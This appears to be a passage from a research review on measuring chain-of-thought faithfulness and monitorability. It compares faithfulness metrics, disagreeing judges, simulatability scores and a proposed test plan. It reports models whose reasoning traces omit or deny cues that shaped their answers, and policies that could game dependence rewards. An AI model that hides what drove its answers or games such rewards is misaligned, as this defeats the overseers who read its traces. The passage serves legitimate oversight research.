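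A self-report can also be separate from the trace, as CREDIT's final line is. Developers could train such reports and leave the reasoning ungraded, so that a reader could check one against the other. In the question about Trotsky's assassin, for example, the trace showed the influence of the metadata that the final line denied. But the same weights produce the trace and the report, so training the report could still change the trace, even if the reward never depends on the trace.

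## How can one tell whether the reasoning became more faithful?

A self-computed reward usually rises during training because training optimises it. The rise shows that the optimisation worked, but the policy may have raised its score without writing more faithful traces. In the CRoS experiments, for example, the model trained on CIR acknowledged the hints it followed at only about half the untrained model's rate.

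Researchers who remove outside models from the reward usually still use one for evaluation. Yu and colleagues, for example, had Gemini-2.5-Flash judge whether traces acknowledged hints after CRoS training. A word search can't easily distinguish deferring to a professor from disagreeing with one, and a frozen copy of the model may share the errors that the policy learned to exploit. But an outside evaluator can make a failed method look successful if it misjudges the traces, as the judges in C²-Faith often did.

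### Do gains on one measure carry over to others?

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model write several traces for each multiple-choice question and scored the traces with one faithfulness measure. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring trace or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and checked whether scores on other measures improved too.

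Four of their six measures alter the trace by cutting it short, adding a mistake, replacing it with filler symbols or rewording its first part. The fifth makes the model unlearn the content of one step and checks whether the answer changes. The sixth compares the prompt words that influence the trace with those that influence the answer.

| Measure used in training | Measure used in testing | Cases that improved |
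|---|---|---|
| One way of altering the trace | Another way of altering the trace | 96 of 144 |
| One way of altering the trace | Unlearning a step | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning a step | Any of the other five | 47 of 55 |

Gains carried over more often than not, but among the four measures that alter the trace, they did not carry over a third of the time. Unlearning looks like the best training target, although the last row leaves out one Llama model whose imitation training had gone badly. Unlearning is also hard to use in mathematics, because making a model forget a number or an operator can disrupt unrelated calculations.

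The rewording test is the most useful check on a dependence reward, because a good trace should lead to the same answer after rewording. A policy that changes its answer whenever anything in its trace changes would do well on the other three alterations and badly on this one. Training on added mistakes lowered the rewording score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues also merged two Llama models, one trained on early answering and the other on filler. The early answering score rose from 0.12 to 0.38 and the adding mistakes score from 0.10 to 0.23, but the rewording score, which is ideally 0, fell from −0.022 to −0.040.

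In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that reprints this study, Sun (2026) argues that no single metric is enough for all tasks. The study did not use reinforcement learning, because the measures took too long to compute. Reinforcement learning can optimize one measure much more strongly, so its gains may carry over less well.

### The same traces, different verdicts

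An evaluation also depends on who reads the traces. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which a cue had moved one of 12 open-weight models to a wrong answer. Three classifiers then decided whether each trace acknowledged the cue:

- A program that searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found acknowledgements in 74.4 per cent of traces.
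- The same program, backed by a panel of three language models that voted on traces without a match, found them in 82.6 per cent.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the trace treated the cue as a reason for the answer, found them in 69.7 per cent.

The first figure is doubtful, because the paper's pattern-search rates for each kind of cue imply about 82 per cent overall. The other two figures are consistent with the breakdown below. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

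| Cue | Patterns and panel (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 97.3 | 53.9 | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6 | 35.5 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4 | 69.9 | 0.36 |
| Unauthorised access to the answer | 88.4 | 79.4 | 0.35 |
| Grading code | 80.6 | 77.7 | 0.42 |

The choice of classifier also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the patterns and panel but seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

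Much of the disagreement concerns traces in which the model mentions a professor's suggestion, claims to analyse the question independently and then gives the professor's answer. The pattern search counts the mention as an acknowledgement, but Claude does not. Young considers both readings defensible. Claude's seems closer to faithfulness here, because the cue had changed the answer and the claim of independence was probably false. Claude could also be too lenient. It counted a remark about the "expected format" as an acknowledgement of metadata. Without human labels, nobody can say which classifier was right more often.

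Even if a training study uses the same judge before and after training, the measured gain can depend on which judge it uses. If training teaches a model that never mentioned the professor's suggestion to write "the professor suggested B, and I agree", one judge's scores would show a large gain and another's almost none.

The disagreement between classifiers affects how much confidence the CRoS results deserve. Acknowledgement of metadata rose from 11.1 per cent in the untrained model to 36.7 per cent. That gain of 25.6 points is well above the 9.5-point gap between Young's two classifiers for that kind of cue. Acknowledgement of a user's opinion rose only from 6.9 to 13.0 per cent, and the classifiers disagreed most about this kind of cue.

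### Does leaving out a cue make a trace unfaithful?

Even if a judge identified every acknowledgement correctly, it would remain unclear what an omission means. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue, with three kinds of evidence, that the cue test confuses incomplete traces with unfaithful ones. A model's computation is spread across its whole network, so any readable account must omit something.

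First, many traces that fail the cue test pass other tests. Replacing such a trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent for one small Llama model. For the same model, unlearning a single step changed the answer in at least half of the testable cases. These traces affected the answer, but so did the traces of the loan model, which never gave nationality as a reason.

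Second, a model may mention the cue if it gets more attempts. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the cue:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of traces that led to the cued answer, c is how many of those mention the cue, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With a professor's opinion as the cue, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16. Two small Llama models stayed below 0.5, and other cues produced little increase.

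A mention of the cue in at least one of 16 traces is weaker evidence of faithful reasoning than it looks. If each trace has a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the cue, at least one of the 16 will mention it 89 per cent of the time. But someone monitoring the model usually reads only the trace that led to its answer, and that trace would omit the cue 87 per cent of the time.

The third argument separates two routes by which a cue can affect the answer:

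direct effect = p(cued answer | cue, original trace) − p(cued answer | no cue, original trace)

indirect effect = p(cued answer | no cue, cued trace) − p(cued answer | no cue, original trace)

The cued trace is the one the model wrote after seeing the cue. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the traces did not mention the professor. So the traces were not purely after-the-fact justifications. But a reader would see an argument for the cued answer with no sign of where it came from.

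Zaman and Srivastava also had trouble identifying omissions. Their judge agreed with their own annotations 80 per cent of the time, but only 36 per cent of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. They repeated the first set of tests on traces that contained no words from the cue and reached the same conclusions.

Omitting a cue does not make the rest of a trace false, and whether the trace acknowledges the cue should not be the only measure of faithfulness. But when a monitor is used to detect a particular influence, omitting that influence is still a failure, no matter how much the answer depended on the trace.

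### Normalized simulatability gain

Cue tests also become less informative as models stop following cues. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a measure that doesn't need misleading cues. As in Counterfactual Simulation Training, an outside model predicts the answer to a related question with and without the explanation. The score is the share of its errors that the explanation removes:

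normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, so the gain is 30 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly drawn from real records. In one task, the model judged whether each of two patients, who differed in at most two characteristics, had heart disease. The gain, averaged over five predictors, ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, but 5 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women and explained that it avoided active intervention, but it swerved when the genders were swapped.

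*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raises the objection that observers in such tests may predict from their own knowledge of the world instead of using the explanation. Subtracting the observers' accuracy without an explanation removes some of this effect. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The replacements produced gains of 28 to 33 per cent, compared with 30 to 36 per cent for the models' own explanations.

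Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference, 1.7 to 4.3 points depending on the model family, as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the gain. Training could therefore raise the score by making explanations more informative in general, so the advantage over borrowed explanations is a better sign of faithfulness than the score itself.

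The score also depends on how consistently the model answers. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used several methods and length limits to train three models to write shorter traces. The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, and changes in the gain correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in trace length (0.46).

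Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes almost entirely from patients' glucose levels, and its traces gave glucose as the deciding factor. After training, its traces still emphasised glucose, but its answers followed glucose less reliably. When it answered the same question repeatedly, the share of answers matching its most common one fell from 99.4 to 83.5 per cent, and the simulatability gain fell from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent. Conversely, a method could raise the gain merely by making answers more consistent. To check for this, Lewis-Lim and colleagues calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always gives the model's most common answer.

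They also found that traces helped least when the change to the question altered the model's answer, which is when prediction mattered most. In those cases, reading the trace lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points, even before training.

A monitor that checked for the influence of cues gave more favourable results for the same trained models. Its score for detecting deference to users' views never fell by more than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. For misleading cues in medical questions, most drops were 0.1 or less, but under the tightest length limit the score fell by more than 0.2 for every model. A study that reported only one of these measures could have concluded that shorter traces were harmful or that they were mostly harmless, depending on which measure it chose.

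### A test plan

Before claiming that training with a dependence reward made a policy's traces more faithful, a team should compare that policy with the untrained model and with one trained on outcome reward alone, using six controls.

| Control | What to do | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| A measure absent from the reward | Reword the trace and check that the answer stays the same | A policy that changes its answer after any alteration |
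| Unseen cues | Test new kinds of cue, not just new wording | Memorised admissions |
| Filler of equal length | Compare the altered trace with neutral text of the same length | Dependence on having some text in place, whatever it contains |
| Several training seeds | Repeat the whole training run for every reward | A result that comes from one lucky run |
| Judges from different model families | Report each judge's result, and have people label a sample | A gain that exists only by one judge's standard |
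| Known intermediate computation | Change a value in the trace and check for the answer that should follow | Working that looks right but did not produce the answer |

Testing with filler and with more than one seed matters because, in Mendi and Bent's experiment, filler changed more decisions than cutting the trace in half, and the reward's apparent effect reversed between seeds. Adding a second judge can be inexpensive. Young paid $48.99 for Claude to read all 10,276 traces.

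The cue test should include cases where the cue made no difference, to catch policies that always report being influenced. It should also measure how often the policy follows a cue without mentioning it, which appears to have become more common with CRoS.

The last control needs a task in which a program can compute every step. For example, the policy might have to start with 7, multiply by 6, subtract 5 and double the result. The correct values are 42, 37 and 74. The program changes 42 to 52 in the trace, deletes everything after it and lets the policy continue. If the policy used the altered value, it will answer 94. If it answers 74, it either corrected the error or did not need the trace, and the new text may show which. Any other answer suggests that the edit disrupted the policy's reasoning. A dependence reward that checks only whether the answer changed would reward 94 and a random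 number equally.

A real test would need longer calculations, because most models can solve this one without writing anything down. The team should first confirm that the policy fails when it has to answer immediately. Even then, the policy might reach the answer by a route that the program does not account for. These calculations also don't test whether a trace would disclose a professor's influence, so the tests with cues are still needed.
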